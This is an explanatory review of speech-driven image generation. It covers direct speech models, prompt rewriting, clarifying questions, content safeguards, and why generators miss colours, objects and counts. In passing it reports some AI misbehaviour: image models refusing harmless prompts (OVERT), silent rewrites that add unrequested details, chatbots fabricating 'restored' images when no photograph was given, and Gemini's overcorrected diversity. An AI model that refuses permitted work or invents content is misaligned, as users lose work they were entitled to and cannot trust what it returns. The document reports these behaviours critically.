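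VoxStudio did better than the other direct models on most measures. On Flickr8k's recordings, its CLIPScore was 30.96, compared with 26.98 for TMT and 23.71 for SpeechCLIP+, even though it was the only one of the three not trained on that collection. That test didn't include a cascade. VoxStudio was also faster than the cascade, taking 22.2 milliseconds to prepare the generator's input compared with 654.3. Neither figure includes the time to generate the image, so the difference is about 0.6 seconds per picture.

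VoxStudio's main advantage is in emotion accuracy, but the gap in the table is inflated because VoxStudio had trained on VoxEmoset and Stable Diffusion had not. When the team trained Stable Diffusion on VoxEmoset's pictures and typed captions, its emotion accuracy rose to 69.38%, above VoxStudio's 67.09% from speech. VoxStudio reached 71.70% when its generator was also trained. With both generators trained on the same pictures, VoxStudio's lead over typed captions shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 2.3, and typed captions still had the better CLIPScore, 31.72 against 29.04.

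Text can indicate a picture's mood well because the mood depends largely on what the picture shows. A caption about mould on a slice of bread suggests a disgusting picture without using the word "disgusting".

Adding emotional speech from VoxEmoset to the training data also made VoxStudio slightly worse at ordinary captions, lowering its CLIPScore on SpokenCOCO from about 29 to 27.27. A larger generator, SDXL, appeared to raise emotion accuracy to 69.26%. However, the paper reports the same three scores for SDXL and for an unrelated experiment on the bottleneck's design, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

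The team also asked 26 people to listen to emotional recordings and choose which of two pictures better represented the emotion. The test covered 25 recordings, five for each emotion. On average, people preferred VoxStudio's picture to the text-prompted one 57.09% of the time. If everyone judged every pair, they made 650 choices, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because all the choices concern the same 25 pairs. A second study, in which 17 people rated realism and accuracy on ordinary captions, also favoured VoxStudio, but only over SpeechCLIP+ and TMT.

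### When tone shows what someone wants

The listeners in the first study judged whether a picture matched the emotion in a voice. Software had produced the voices, so there were no speakers to ask whether they wanted that emotion in the picture.

VoxStudio changes what it draws according to the speaker's tone. One of its test captions describes a tomato cut into sections on a white plate. When the voice sounded disgusted, the model drew a distorted tomato. That picture might suit someone making a poster about food poisoning, but not someone making a menu who sounds disgusted because the last three pictures were wrong.

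In VoxEmoset, a disgusted voice always comes with a picture labelled "disgust". With real users, the tone is only evidence, and its strength depends on how often people use that tone when they want something else:

odds(wanted | tone) = odds(wanted) × P(tone | wanted) / P(tone | not wanted)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 20 people who ask for a picture of a sliced tomato wants it to look revolting, and that half of those people sound disgusted, as do 5% of the others. Of 2,000 people, 50 would sound disgusted and want a revolting tomato, and 95 would sound disgusted but not want one. If a model drew a revolting tomato every time it detected disgust, only 34% of those pictures would match what the person wanted, even though the tone is ten times as common among people who want a revolting tomato.

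A fairer test would have each caption read in all five emotions and count how often the picture matched the emotion in the voice. Lee and colleagues show examples of the same words producing different pictures, and of pictures made from real people's emotional recordings, but they give no success rate for either. The synthetic voices were modelled on acted emotions and filtered to remove unclear samples, so their emotions are easier to recognise than those of most people asking a phone for a picture.

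The captions are also a poor substitute for requests. They average 10 or 11 words and describe an existing picture, whereas the poster request has 28 words, including a correction and an exclusion. Using tone to recognise a correction such as "no, two brown pears" is probably more useful than detecting disgust, because it bears directly on what the speaker wants. Neither VoxStudio's training nor its tests focused on this.

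Skipping the transcript doesn't prevent misrecognition either, as VoxStudio's confusion of a bagel with a Beagle shows.

A cascade could keep some of the tone if a classifier labeled the voice as sad or hurried and passed the label on with the transcript. The language model could ignore the label, use it, or ask the user about it, and the user could delete it. Lee and colleagues did not test this arrangement. They considered EmoGen, an image model that accepts an emotion as a separate input, but left it out because its trained version wasn't public and their own copy performed worse than the original.

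The scores also come from an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, so they are weak evidence of how a direct speech model would perform with a current one. A cascade can switch to any new generator that accepts text prompts. To connect VoxStudio's audio encoding to a new generator, engineers need access to the generator's internal layers and have to retrain the bottleneck. Direct speech models will therefore probably lag behind cascades in image quality unless the makers of the best generators build speech input themselves.

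### Omni models

Omni models could avoid this problem because one developer trains speech input and image output together, but they are still uncommon. *Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 models that combine several kinds of data, including its own, and only six of them both accept speech and generate images.

Dynin-Omni uses a single vocabulary of 126,080 text tokens, 8,192 image tokens and 4,096 speech tokens. Each second of speech becomes 25 tokens, so a ten-second request for a poster would become 250. To generate a picture, the model starts with every image token blank, predicts them all at once, erases the predictions with the lowest confidence and predicts those tokens again. Kim and colleagues used 16 such rounds in their image tests.

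In principle, the speech tokens could guide the picture with no text in between. But the tokeniser converts only the meaning of the speech into tokens and handles vocal style separately, so much of the tone is probably lost before it reaches the model. A bigger obstacle is that the training examples went from speech to text, from text to speech and from text to images, among other combinations, but not from speech to images. The model may still be able to combine these skills, since all the tokens share one network.

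Dynin-Omni's image results come from typed prompts. It scored 0.87 out of 1 on GenEval, which checks whether images match the objects, counts, colours and positions in short prompts. It scored 1.00 for single objects, 0.81 for counting and 0.73 for giving each of two objects its own colour. Two other omni models that accept speech, NExT-OMNI and Naver's HyperCLOVAX-8B-Omni, scored 0.85 and 0.64 on the same typed test.

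Dynin-Omni's speech results come from a different task, transcribing audiobooks, in which it got 2.1% of words wrong on clear recordings and 4.8% on harder ones. A developer could have it transcribe a request and then draw from the transcript, which would make it a cascade inside a single model. Neither set of results shows how well it draws directly from speech.

*Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, describes a looser connection. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and a second network condenses every 30 seconds into 200 tokens, which are meant to keep intonation and emotion as well as words. A language model takes in those tokens and produces one set that specifies the image generator's task and another that describes the content of the picture. Small connecting networks pass both sets to PixWizard, an existing diffusion model that stays fixed.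 Tone could therefore affect the picture, but only if the language model carries it over into the tokens it produces.

The speech tests in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* measure spoken or written answers, while its image generation tests are standard ones that compare the model with text-prompted generators. On WISE, which uses written prompts that call for general knowledge, the model scored 0.44, compared with 0.43 for PixWizard alone and 0.63 for Qwen-Image, a specialised generator. Its Fréchet inception distance was 18.04, worse than PixWizard's 11.99. Connecting PixWizard to a model that understands speech brought little or no improvement on these tests.

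The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could record people reading GenEval's prompts, then give one omni model both the recordings and the written prompts to measure the modality gap between speech and text. To find out whether direct speech input helps, they would also need to give the same model a transcript of each recording.

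## Ambiguous requests, prompt rewriting and unstated wishes

A system can recognise every word of the poster request, understand the correction to the pears, and still have many possible posters to choose from. The speaker hasn't said whether the picture should be a photograph or a drawing, how big it should be, or what stands behind the vase. A language model often fills some of these gaps by rewriting the request, and the image generator fills the rest. The experiments on rewriting and clarifying questions described here all used typed requests.

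### Several meanings, or too little detail

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified requests, which have a clear meaning but don't fully describe the picture.

The poster request is ambiguous in several places. "No flowers in it" could refer to the vase or to the whole poster, although a poster with no flowers anywhere would satisfy both readings. "Left of" usually means the viewer's left, and a round vase has no left side of its own. But if the pears had to go to the left of a baker facing the viewer, "left" could mean the baker's left, which is the viewer's right. Speech adds an ambiguity that quotation marks can prevent in typed text. When spoken, "Write Flour and Salt at the top" could mean that the lettering should read "Flour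 and Salt at the Top".

Grammar causes other ambiguities. In "a baker holding a cat with a red hat", either the baker or the cat could be wearing the hat. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) describes the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark, a collection of ambiguous prompts. It also describes a system from the benchmark's team in which a language model, placed between the person and the image generator, settles the meaning by interacting with the person.

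An assistant with access to a camera, such as Gemini's voice mode, could sometimes use what the camera shows to work out what a speaker means by "it". However, *IntentLens* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models used a picture to find the right reading of an ambiguous question only 53.22% of the time, compared with 88.97% for people.

Missing details differ in how much they matter. *LHAW* (2026) sorts them by what happens when AI agents repeatedly attempt a task without them. A missing detail is "outcome-critical" if the agents consistently fail, "divergent" if their attempts end differently, and "benign" if it makes no real difference. For the poster, the shape of the pear stalks is probably benign, and the choice between a photograph and a drawing is divergent. The size is outcome-critical if the poster has to fit a particular window. An image generator returns a picture in all three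 cases, so the person isn't warned when an important detail is missing.

*AM-Bench* (2026), another test of AI agents, checks separately for gaps in a task's goal, context and constraints. The most serious gap in the poster request is in the goal, because the speaker never mentions that people have to read the lettering from across the street.

Even long, detailed prompts contain vague wording. *FiRe* (2026), which presents a system for checking and refining generated pictures, found that 554 of the 1,065 prompts in a test called DPG-Bench contained expressions that are hard to verify from a picture. The system discarded more than 91% of these expressions before checking. If someone asks for an "inviting" poster, an automatic checker may therefore never test whether the poster is inviting.

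### How prompt rewriting works

The rewriter receives the person's request (a transcript if they spoke) and a fixed instruction from the developer. In a chatbot, it may also receive earlier messages. It returns a longer description, which becomes the prompt.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) publish the instruction they gave the language model GPT-4o, which was to write a more detailed version of a short prompt in under 110 words. The instruction includes three examples. In one, "a photo of two backpacks" becomes a black backpack and a navy blue one, side by side on a wooden floor, each with several zipped compartments. In another, a dog to the right of a teddy bear becomes a golden retriever with a calm expression. From such examples, the model learns to add colours, breeds and flooring that are not in the original prompt.

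A rewriter that followed this pattern might turn the poster request into "two ripe brown pears on a rustic wooden table, left of an empty cobalt-blue ceramic vase, in soft morning light, with 'Flour and Salt' in elegant lettering at the top". This version keeps all eight constraints and resolves the correction. It also adds a table, a material, a time of day and a style of lettering.

Users may never see how their prompts are rewritten. The standard developer interface for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image model, sent every prompt to GPT-4 for rewriting first. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) notes that this happened silently. A visible transcript doesn't solve the problem, because it shows the recognized speech and not what the rewriter added. Someone who uses ChatGPT's Dictation can correct "flower" to "flour" before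 sending the request but still can't control whether the rewriter adds a wooden table.

### Where rewriting helps

Developers trained many recent generators on detailed, rewritten prompts, so a long prompt resembles the training examples more closely than a short one does. Kamath and colleagues used human judges to measure the effect of longer prompts, because GenEval's automatic scores no longer matched human opinion well. Three people judged whether each GenEval picture matched the original short prompt. The team also tested prompts that combine three to ten constraints, taken from its new benchmark, GenEval 2. One person checked each of those pictures, and the GenEval 2 figures are strict scores.

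| Generator | GenEval, original prompt | GenEval, rewritten | GenEval 2, original prompt | GenEval 2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 95.3% | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 92.8% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 95.1% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 94.8% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 96.7% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Rewriting prompts cut FLUX.1-dev's failure rate on GenEval from 26.9% to 4.7%. It cut the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, by about half, from 6.9% to 3.3%. On the harder prompts, Gemini gained only 1.3 percentage points. The judges checked about 400 of those prompts, so that is about five more correct images, which could be chance. FLUX.1-dev nearly doubled its score on the same prompts but still failed about 70% of them.

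These generators are now old. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, tested rewriting on GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, using a collection of deliberately difficult prompts. They compared PromptEnhancer-32B, a model trained to rewrite image prompts, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. These are the strict scores overall and for five of the nine skills:

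| Skill | No rewriting | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculation | 6.5% | 15.2% | 55.8% |
| Text in the picture | 30.4% | 26.9% | 62.2% |
| Physical consistency | 8.1% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2% | 16.7% | 24.3% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| All nine skills | 14.9% | 15.1% | 33.0% |

Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the overall score, while PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference. The largest gain came on prompts that require an unstated calculation, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Without rewriting, the image model has to find suitable numbers as well as draw the dice. A language model can work out beforehand that sixteen sixes and seven fives add up to 131, and specify those dice in the rewritten prompt. The image model still has to draw the right number of each, which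 is hard.

Another prompt describes three football teams and gives two results: Swifts 1–1 Otters, and Otters 2–0 Badgers. The image should show the bottom team's captain celebrating and the top team's substitutes sitting with their heads in their hands. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none. A rewriter that works this out can ask for a celebrating captain in purple, the Badgers' colour, and miserable substitutes in green, the Otters' colour. If it only adds details such as sunlight and grass, the generator still has to work out the standings.

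While building the test, Hu and colleagues noticed that an agent could calculate the result and put it in the prompt, so they told the model that wrote the tasks to avoid such cases. The jump from 6.5% to 55.8% suggests that many remained. This is good news for someone who wants a picture, because it doesn't matter to them which part of the system does the arithmetic. But if the rewriter gets the arithmetic wrong, the picture will be wrong even if it follows the rewritten prompt exactly.

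Rewriting seems to help least when the difficulty lies in the drawing. Spatial reasoning scores were lower with either rewriter than with none. Some of this could be chance. When Hu and colleagues reran GPT-Image-2.5 without rewriting, its score on one skill moved by 7 points, more than the 5.9-point drop with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, there's no sign of a gain. Words can give the exact total on a set of dice, but they can't easily specify where every edge belongs in a three-point perspective drawing.

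The poster's only hidden calculation is the correction to the pears. It is closer to the GenEval prompts, where rewriting helped weaker generators most and added only a few points to a better one's score.

### Details nobody asked for

In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, judges compared each picture with the original prompt. A picture of a black backpack and a navy one therefore counts as correct for "two backpacks", even if the person had imagined a matching pair. Such scores can show that a rewriter kept the requirements, but not that the person wanted what it added.

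An experiment by Jahani and colleagues comes closer to measuring intent. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 people a target picture, which stood in for the picture in someone's head, and asked them to reproduce it by typing at least ten prompts. Participants used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with their prompts left mostly unchanged, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. They didn't know that the system might change what they typed. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their average similarity to the target.

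People produced images closer to the target with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but automatic prompt rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. About half of the improvement had come from people changing their prompts as they learned what the better model could do. Silent rewriting plausibly makes this learning harder, because someone who changes one word can't tell what difference it made if the rewriter changes twenty others.

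The rewriter and both generators are obsolete, so the 58% isn't an estimate for current products. The task was also unusual, because most people who ask for a poster have a vaguer idea of what they want and may welcome suggestions. But no rewriter can infer an unstated preference without other evidence of it. This would explain why rewriting can lower scores here, where most additions are wrong because the target is specific, yet raise them on GenEval, where short prompts leave most of the picture open and almost any sensible addition is acceptable.

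A poor rewriter can also make the picture less faithful to what the person did ask for. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithT2I, a test with dense prompts and ten questions about each resulting picture. When LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model with no special training for the task, rewrote the prompts, the share of correct answers fell from 62.1% to 55.0%, as judged by Gemini. Scores from two other judge models also fell. In one example, the prompt described an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", and the picture made from a text-only rewriter's version contained a coffee table.

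Liu and colleagues write that every rewriting method beat the original prompts, but their own figures for LLaMA contradict this. In their study with 62 people, however, LLaMA's untrained rewrites did better than the original prompts. Participants ranked four pictures by how faithfully they matched the prompt, and the rewrites had an average rank of 2.63, compared with 3.65 for the original prompts, where 1 is best. The overall look of the pictures may have influenced participants, while the ten questions picked up individual mistakes. Participants also judged only 60 samples, so the two results may not cover the same prompts.

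Better training avoids much of the damage. To train a rewriter called FaithRewriter, Liu and colleagues generated a picture from each rewritten prompt, used a second model to identify what had gone wrong, then corrected the prompt and generated the picture again. They kept the corrected prompt only if it fixed the error without causing a new one. A small language model trained on these corrections raised the score to 74.8% with the same judge, and it needs no pictures once trained. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) also uses failed pictures to revise prompts, but does so while handling each request. It argues that ordinary expansion can't identify which part of a prompt is hardest to generate, such as a barn "that does not shelter any sheep".

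Rewriting can also lose a constraint by making the prompt too long. Some generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a text encoder that accepts only 77 tokens and cuts off the rest. Kamath and colleagues found that their longer prompts often exceeded the limit, but that the missing part mostly described style. The poster request ends with its lettering, so if a rewriter kept that order and described the pears at length, the encoder could cut off "Flour and Salt".

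Sometimes a system invents the entire picture. In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (June 2026) followed up reports that ChatGPT would "restore" a photograph that nobody had attached. When he attached nothing, ChatGPT correctly replied that there was no photograph, but when he attached a blank white image, it produced unsettling scenes. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but made up pictures when he attached nothing.

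A few trials by one reporter can't show how often this happens. His prompt also included "No questions, no explanatory text, just the restored image", which he suspects contributed. The result depended on the photograph, which the system couldn't guess, so the only useful reply was to ask for it, and the prompt discouraged that.

### Default people and places

Even without a rewriter, a generator has to fill in every detail the prompt leaves out, and its training pictures influence what it chooses. Hahn and colleagues give the example of "a breakfast plate". People from different cultures imagine different food, but a typical generator draws a generic breakfast, so only people who want something else, such as an Indian breakfast, have to say so.

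A system can handle this in two ways without asking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people who ask for a breakfast plate want one cuisine, 30% want a second and 10% a third. If the system always draws the most common choice, it satisfies 60% of people and fails the same 40% every time. If it picks a cuisine at random in those proportions, it satisfies

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

or 46% of people. Variety spreads the failures more evenly, but there are more of them. With several pictures per request, variety becomes more useful, because the person can choose.

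The same choice arises when a prompt asks for "a doctor" or "a family", where a narrow default can reinforce a stereotype. Google tried to avoid this with Gemini and overcorrected. In February 2024 it suspended Gemini's pictures of people after the system drew racially diverse groups where they were historically inaccurate, including as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It restored the feature later that year and has since replaced the image models involved, so the episode isn't evidence about current error rates. But a rule that adds variety to "a doctor" can still do harm when a request's time and place already imply who should appear.

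### Asking instead of guessing

Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind built prototypes that ask the person what they want. A language model first lists the objects the picture might contain, their properties and how they relate. It gives each item a probability and an importance score. Given a request for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might estimate a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that a fork appears.

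The prototype then asks about a detail that is both uncertain and important. The type of food matters more than the type of wood, so it asks about the food and offers a few answers to choose from. It adds the reply to the prompt, updates its list and repeats the process. The person can also edit the list directly. For the poster, such a system should ask whether to make a photograph or a drawing long before it asks about the glaze on the vase. However, the language model estimates the importance scores itself, and the prototype assumes they are the same for everyone.

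To test the prototypes, the team gave a simulated user a target picture and a short description of it. The prototype could ask the simulated user questions before generating an image. The images were scored with VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text. Within five rounds of questions, the prototype's images scored at least twice as high as images made from the short description alone. In a separate comparison of 550 prompt-image pairs, people preferred the prototype's pictures more than 80% of the time.

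Much of this advantage is unsurprising, since the system that asked questions had up to five more pieces of information. A simulated user also has an exact goal from the start and doesn't tire of questions. A real bakery owner may not know whether she prefers a photograph until she sees one. More than 90% of the people surveyed expected clarifying questions to be helpful, but only 58% thought the feature could be valuable in their work very soon or immediately.

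*IntentLens* cites a separate study of models that answer questions about pictures, which also found clarification to be the most effective remedy for unclear requests among those that don't require retraining. But questions cost time. If p is the chance that the system's best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong picture and c is the cost of a question, and if the answer always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

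(1 − p) × L > c

If a wrong picture wastes 40 seconds and a question takes 10, the system should ask whenever its best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. If the picture would go straight to a printer, the loss from a wrong one is far larger, and the system should ask even when its guess is fairly likely to be right.

Careful interpretation can be slow, even without counting the time a person takes to answer questions. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) presents a system in which language models interpret the prompt, including its ambiguous terms, before a generator draws the picture and an editor corrects it. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the system scored 0.813 on VQAScore and took 45.7 seconds per picture, while the commercial generator FLUX1.1-pro scored 0.766 and took 3.4 seconds. The language model took up about half of the 45.7 seconds, and a slower image generator took up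 most of the rest.

When a picture takes only 3.4 seconds to make, it may be quicker to make both a photograph and a drawing and let the person choose than to ask which they want. This works well for ambiguous details that are easy to judge by eye, but not for the size of the shop window, which the person has to provide.

A question fits naturally into a spoken conversation, but a list of options takes longer to hear than to read, and the answer has to pass through speech recognition again. OpenAI's sample instruction to ask about unclear details doesn't show how often its model does so. A short summary before generation, such as "two pears, empty vase, photograph style", would let the speaker correct a wrong assumption without answering a series of questions.

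### Requests that content rules change

A system can block a request outright, or it can produce a picture that follows the provider's rules but differs from what the person asked for, which is harder to notice than a block.

In OpenAI's safety test of Sunburst, 77.0% of the deliberately provocative typed prompts produced a picture that broke no rules. That share was 10.4% for sexual content, where the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts, and 90.4% for political content, where they blocked 9.2%.

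OpenAI recorded whether each picture broke its rules, but not whether it matched the request. Some of the acceptable pictures may have followed a harmless reading of the prompt, and others may have left out the forbidden part. Someone who asks for political satire could therefore receive a bland picture and not know whether the generator misinterpreted the request or the safeguards removed the satire.

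Content rules also affect harmless requests. According to *OVERT* (2025), many image models refuse prompts that pose no real risk. The paper offers 4,600 such prompts in nine categories to measure the problem. Because these prompts are designed to trigger unnecessary refusals, a model's refusal rate on them would overstate how often it refuses everyday requests.

Speech recognition can turn a harmless request into a suspicious one. A bombe is a domed ice-cream dessert, and many English speakers pronounce it like "bomb". If a pastry chef asks for "a bombe on a silver tray" and the system transcribes this as "a bomb on a silver tray", a safety check on the text could block the request, or the generator could draw an explosive.

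## Why image generators miss parts of a clear prompt

An image generator can make mistakes even when the poster request has come through the earlier steps intact. Given the prompt "two brown pears to the left of an empty blue vase, with the words Flour and Salt at the top", it can still produce a brown vase, a third pear or a misspelt word. Researchers have traced some of these errors to particular parts of the generator, mostly in open models, which they can inspect and alter. Their experiments use typed prompts or numerical codes, so speech recognition does not affect the results.

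### How words steer the picture

The generator first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector that depends partly on the words around it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Many newer generators use a language model instead, such as Google's T5 or Gemma.

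Cross-attention carries the text vectors into the picture with the same formula, softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V, that VoxStudio uses for speech. Q again holds one query per location in the unfinished picture, but K and V now hold one key and one value per token of the prompt, as *TextPixs* (2025) describes. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each location's query matches each token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax then turns a location's divided scores s into positive weights:

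weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The location then receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Consider a location where the vase is taking shape, with d = 4, so that √d = 2. These invented scores, before the division, show how the vase can turn out blue or brown:

| Token | Score, blue vase | Weight | Score, brown vase | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 2 | 6% | 6 | 41% |
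| pears | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| blue | 6 | 46% | 4 | 15% |
| vase | 6 | 46% | 6 | 41% |

With the scores on the right, "brown" contributes almost three times as much to the location as "blue" does, so the vase will probably be brown. The formula has no grammatical rule that restricts "brown" to the pears. Matching each color to the right object depends on what the encoder has put into the vectors and how the generator has learned to use them.

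A real generator has many sets of queries, keys and values, called attention heads, and repeats the calculation in many layers at every denoising pass. Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, process text and picture tokens together instead of in a separate cross-attention step, but they still have to match words to the right parts of the picture.

### Colours on the wrong object

Matching each property to its object is called attribute binding. *T2I-CompBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test of it. Its 6,000 prompts cover colours, shapes, textures, positions, other relationships such as holding or watching, and complex combinations, with 1,000 prompts for each. Given "A room with blue curtains and a yellow chair", a generator might draw yellow curtains and a blue chair. To score attributes, the team has a model answer a separate question about each object,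 such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and multiplies the probabilities of "yes", so one wrong colour lowers the whole score. The generators originally tested, such as Stable Diffusion v2, are now obsolete.

Image generators handled a single coloured object well. *VSC* (2025) took attribute-object pairs out of prompts that described several objects and gave them to Stable Diffusion 2.1 one at a time. The model scored between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1, so its trouble began when a prompt combined several objects and properties.

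Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention causes the mix-ups. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, they used grammar software to work out which adjective belonged to which noun. During the first 25 of 50 denoising passes, they nudged the unfinished picture so that related words, such as "brown" and "pears", had their strongest attention in the same places and unrelated words did not. The share of attributes on the right object rose from 59% to 95% on simple prompts with two objects, and from 48% to 75% on prompts with up to three modifiers per object.

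The team left the trained model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged, so misplaced attention must have been part of the cause. But outside software supplied the grammar, so the experiment can't show whether the encoder had already lost it.

CLIP has trouble with word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP could match a picture of coloured shapes with the right one of two captions, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". On three datasets, CLIP chose correctly 50–56% of the time, hardly better than chance. Researchers therefore call it a "bag of words" model, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

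Yet simple classifiers trained on either CLIP's text vectors or its picture vectors alone could recover which colour went with which object. Both encodings contain this information, but it doesn't help CLIP compare text with pictures.

*ORCA* (2026) makes the same argument about image generators. It says that the text encoder keeps the prompt's structure in a form shaped by language, not vision, and that ordinary training doesn't directly reward the generator for aligning the two. *ORCA* added a training signal that does. One generator trained this way scored 0.291 on GenEval, the test of objects, counts, colours and positions, after 200,000 training steps, beating the best comparison model after 400,000. The gain supports the argument, although 0.291 is still a poor score.

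Using a language model as the encoder doesn't automatically link colours to objects either. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts with T5, then replaced every vector except those for one word or phrase with blank padding and had the generator FLUX-schnell draw what remained. When they kept only the vector for "dog" from "a green dog", the image showed a dog with no sign of green. Of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, 89% showed no transfer of meaning from one to the other in this test. The generator therefore usually has to combine "green" with "dog" itself.

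A better encoder may change which remedy works. *CCG Diffusion* compared several remedies on Stable Diffusion, which uses the CLIP encoder, and Sana, which uses Gemma. Adjusting attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more, while adding written placement instructions to the prompt tended to help Sana more. For colours, the written instructions helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as they helped Sana. The paper suggests that Gemma represents these instructions well enough for the generator to use them.

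### Missing objects

Rassin's human judges also found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 left out 21% of objects on simple prompts and 37% on natural sentences with at least two colour words. Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method, strengthens attention to whichever object's word has the least. It cut omissions to 1.4% on the simple prompts but only to 33% on the natural sentences. Weak attention seems to explain most missing objects in simple prompts, but something else causes many of the omissions in the longer natural sentences.

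Image generators lose some objects when they encode the prompt, before they make the image. T5 splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", and Kaplan and colleagues found that only "lic" produced a pelican when used alone. In their prompts, 89% of the words or phrases had at least one token that could produce the object by itself. When no token could, the object was usually missing from the image made with the full prompt too.

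The surplus tokens can also make pictures less faithful to the prompt. When the team blanked them out in 339 prompts, the share of pictures that matched rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, as judged by a vision-language model.

### The dispute over counting

Researchers disagree about whether counting fails because the encoder represents the number imprecisely or because the generator can't act on it. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) attributes part of the problem in early models to CLIP, but notes that generators with language-model encoders, such as DALL-E 3, also miscount. It tested four ways of rewording the number, including as a sum or a grid, on each of four generators, and accuracy fell in 14 of the 16 cases.

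*DifFRACT* (2026) offers evidence that an image generator can represent a requested number imprecisely. It traced which of a generator's internal features became active for prompts requesting one, three and five red apples. The features on the picture side were nearly identical, while those on the text side differed. "Five" also activated features for neighbouring numbers. In prompts that asked for five objects, amplifying the features for "four" produced about five and a half objects on average, and amplifying those for "five" produced more than six. The text features affect how many objects appear, but they don't specify an exact number.

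Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, attribute counting errors to the generator. They further trained three existing models on artificial pictures containing 1 to 50 objects each. The models ranged from 2.5 to 12 billion parameters and the training sets from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures, but the models always drew exactly the right number of objects less than 23% of the time.

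The team then examined the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. When they asked for 30 to 50 objects, each noise pattern tended to produce a particular number of them, regardless of the number requested. Starting from noise arranged to suit the requested count raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%. On more natural scenes with two to six objects, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 86.3%.

In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested both explanations in November 2026. They kept the object and the starting noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. People who didn't know the request counted the objects in 3,088 pictures. The middle columns below cover pairs of pictures whose counts differed, and show how often the picture with the larger requested number had more objects. A score of 50% would mean the number had no consistent effect.

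| Generator | Text encoder | Requests for 2–8 | Requests for 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 and CLIP | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | CLIP | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five models follow the requested number of objects fairly well when it is small. Above ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following it, while FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still follow it loosely. These results cover only 16 types of object, so small differences between models mean little.

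Information about the number in a prompt reaches the image generator. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a simple statistical model used a CLIP vector that summarises the prompt to put large numbers in the right order in 89% of pairs. Swapping the number word during the first few denoising steps also changed the number of objects in the image, but not reliably in the direction of the new number.

The noise also does not determine the count by itself. Yue and Vance took prompts that asked for a large number of objects and changed the number while keeping the noise the same. The objects stayed in roughly the same arrangement, but their count changed about as much as it did with entirely new noise.

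Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the right number of objects more often when the pair started it from a noisy grid containing that number of objects. People found the right count in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the number appeared only in the prompt. The model can evidently draw large groups, but it lacks a dependable way to turn a number word into an arrangement. The blurred features that *DifFRACT* found could still explain smaller errors, such as drawing six apples instead of five, because putting numbers in the right order doesn't require a precise representation of each one.

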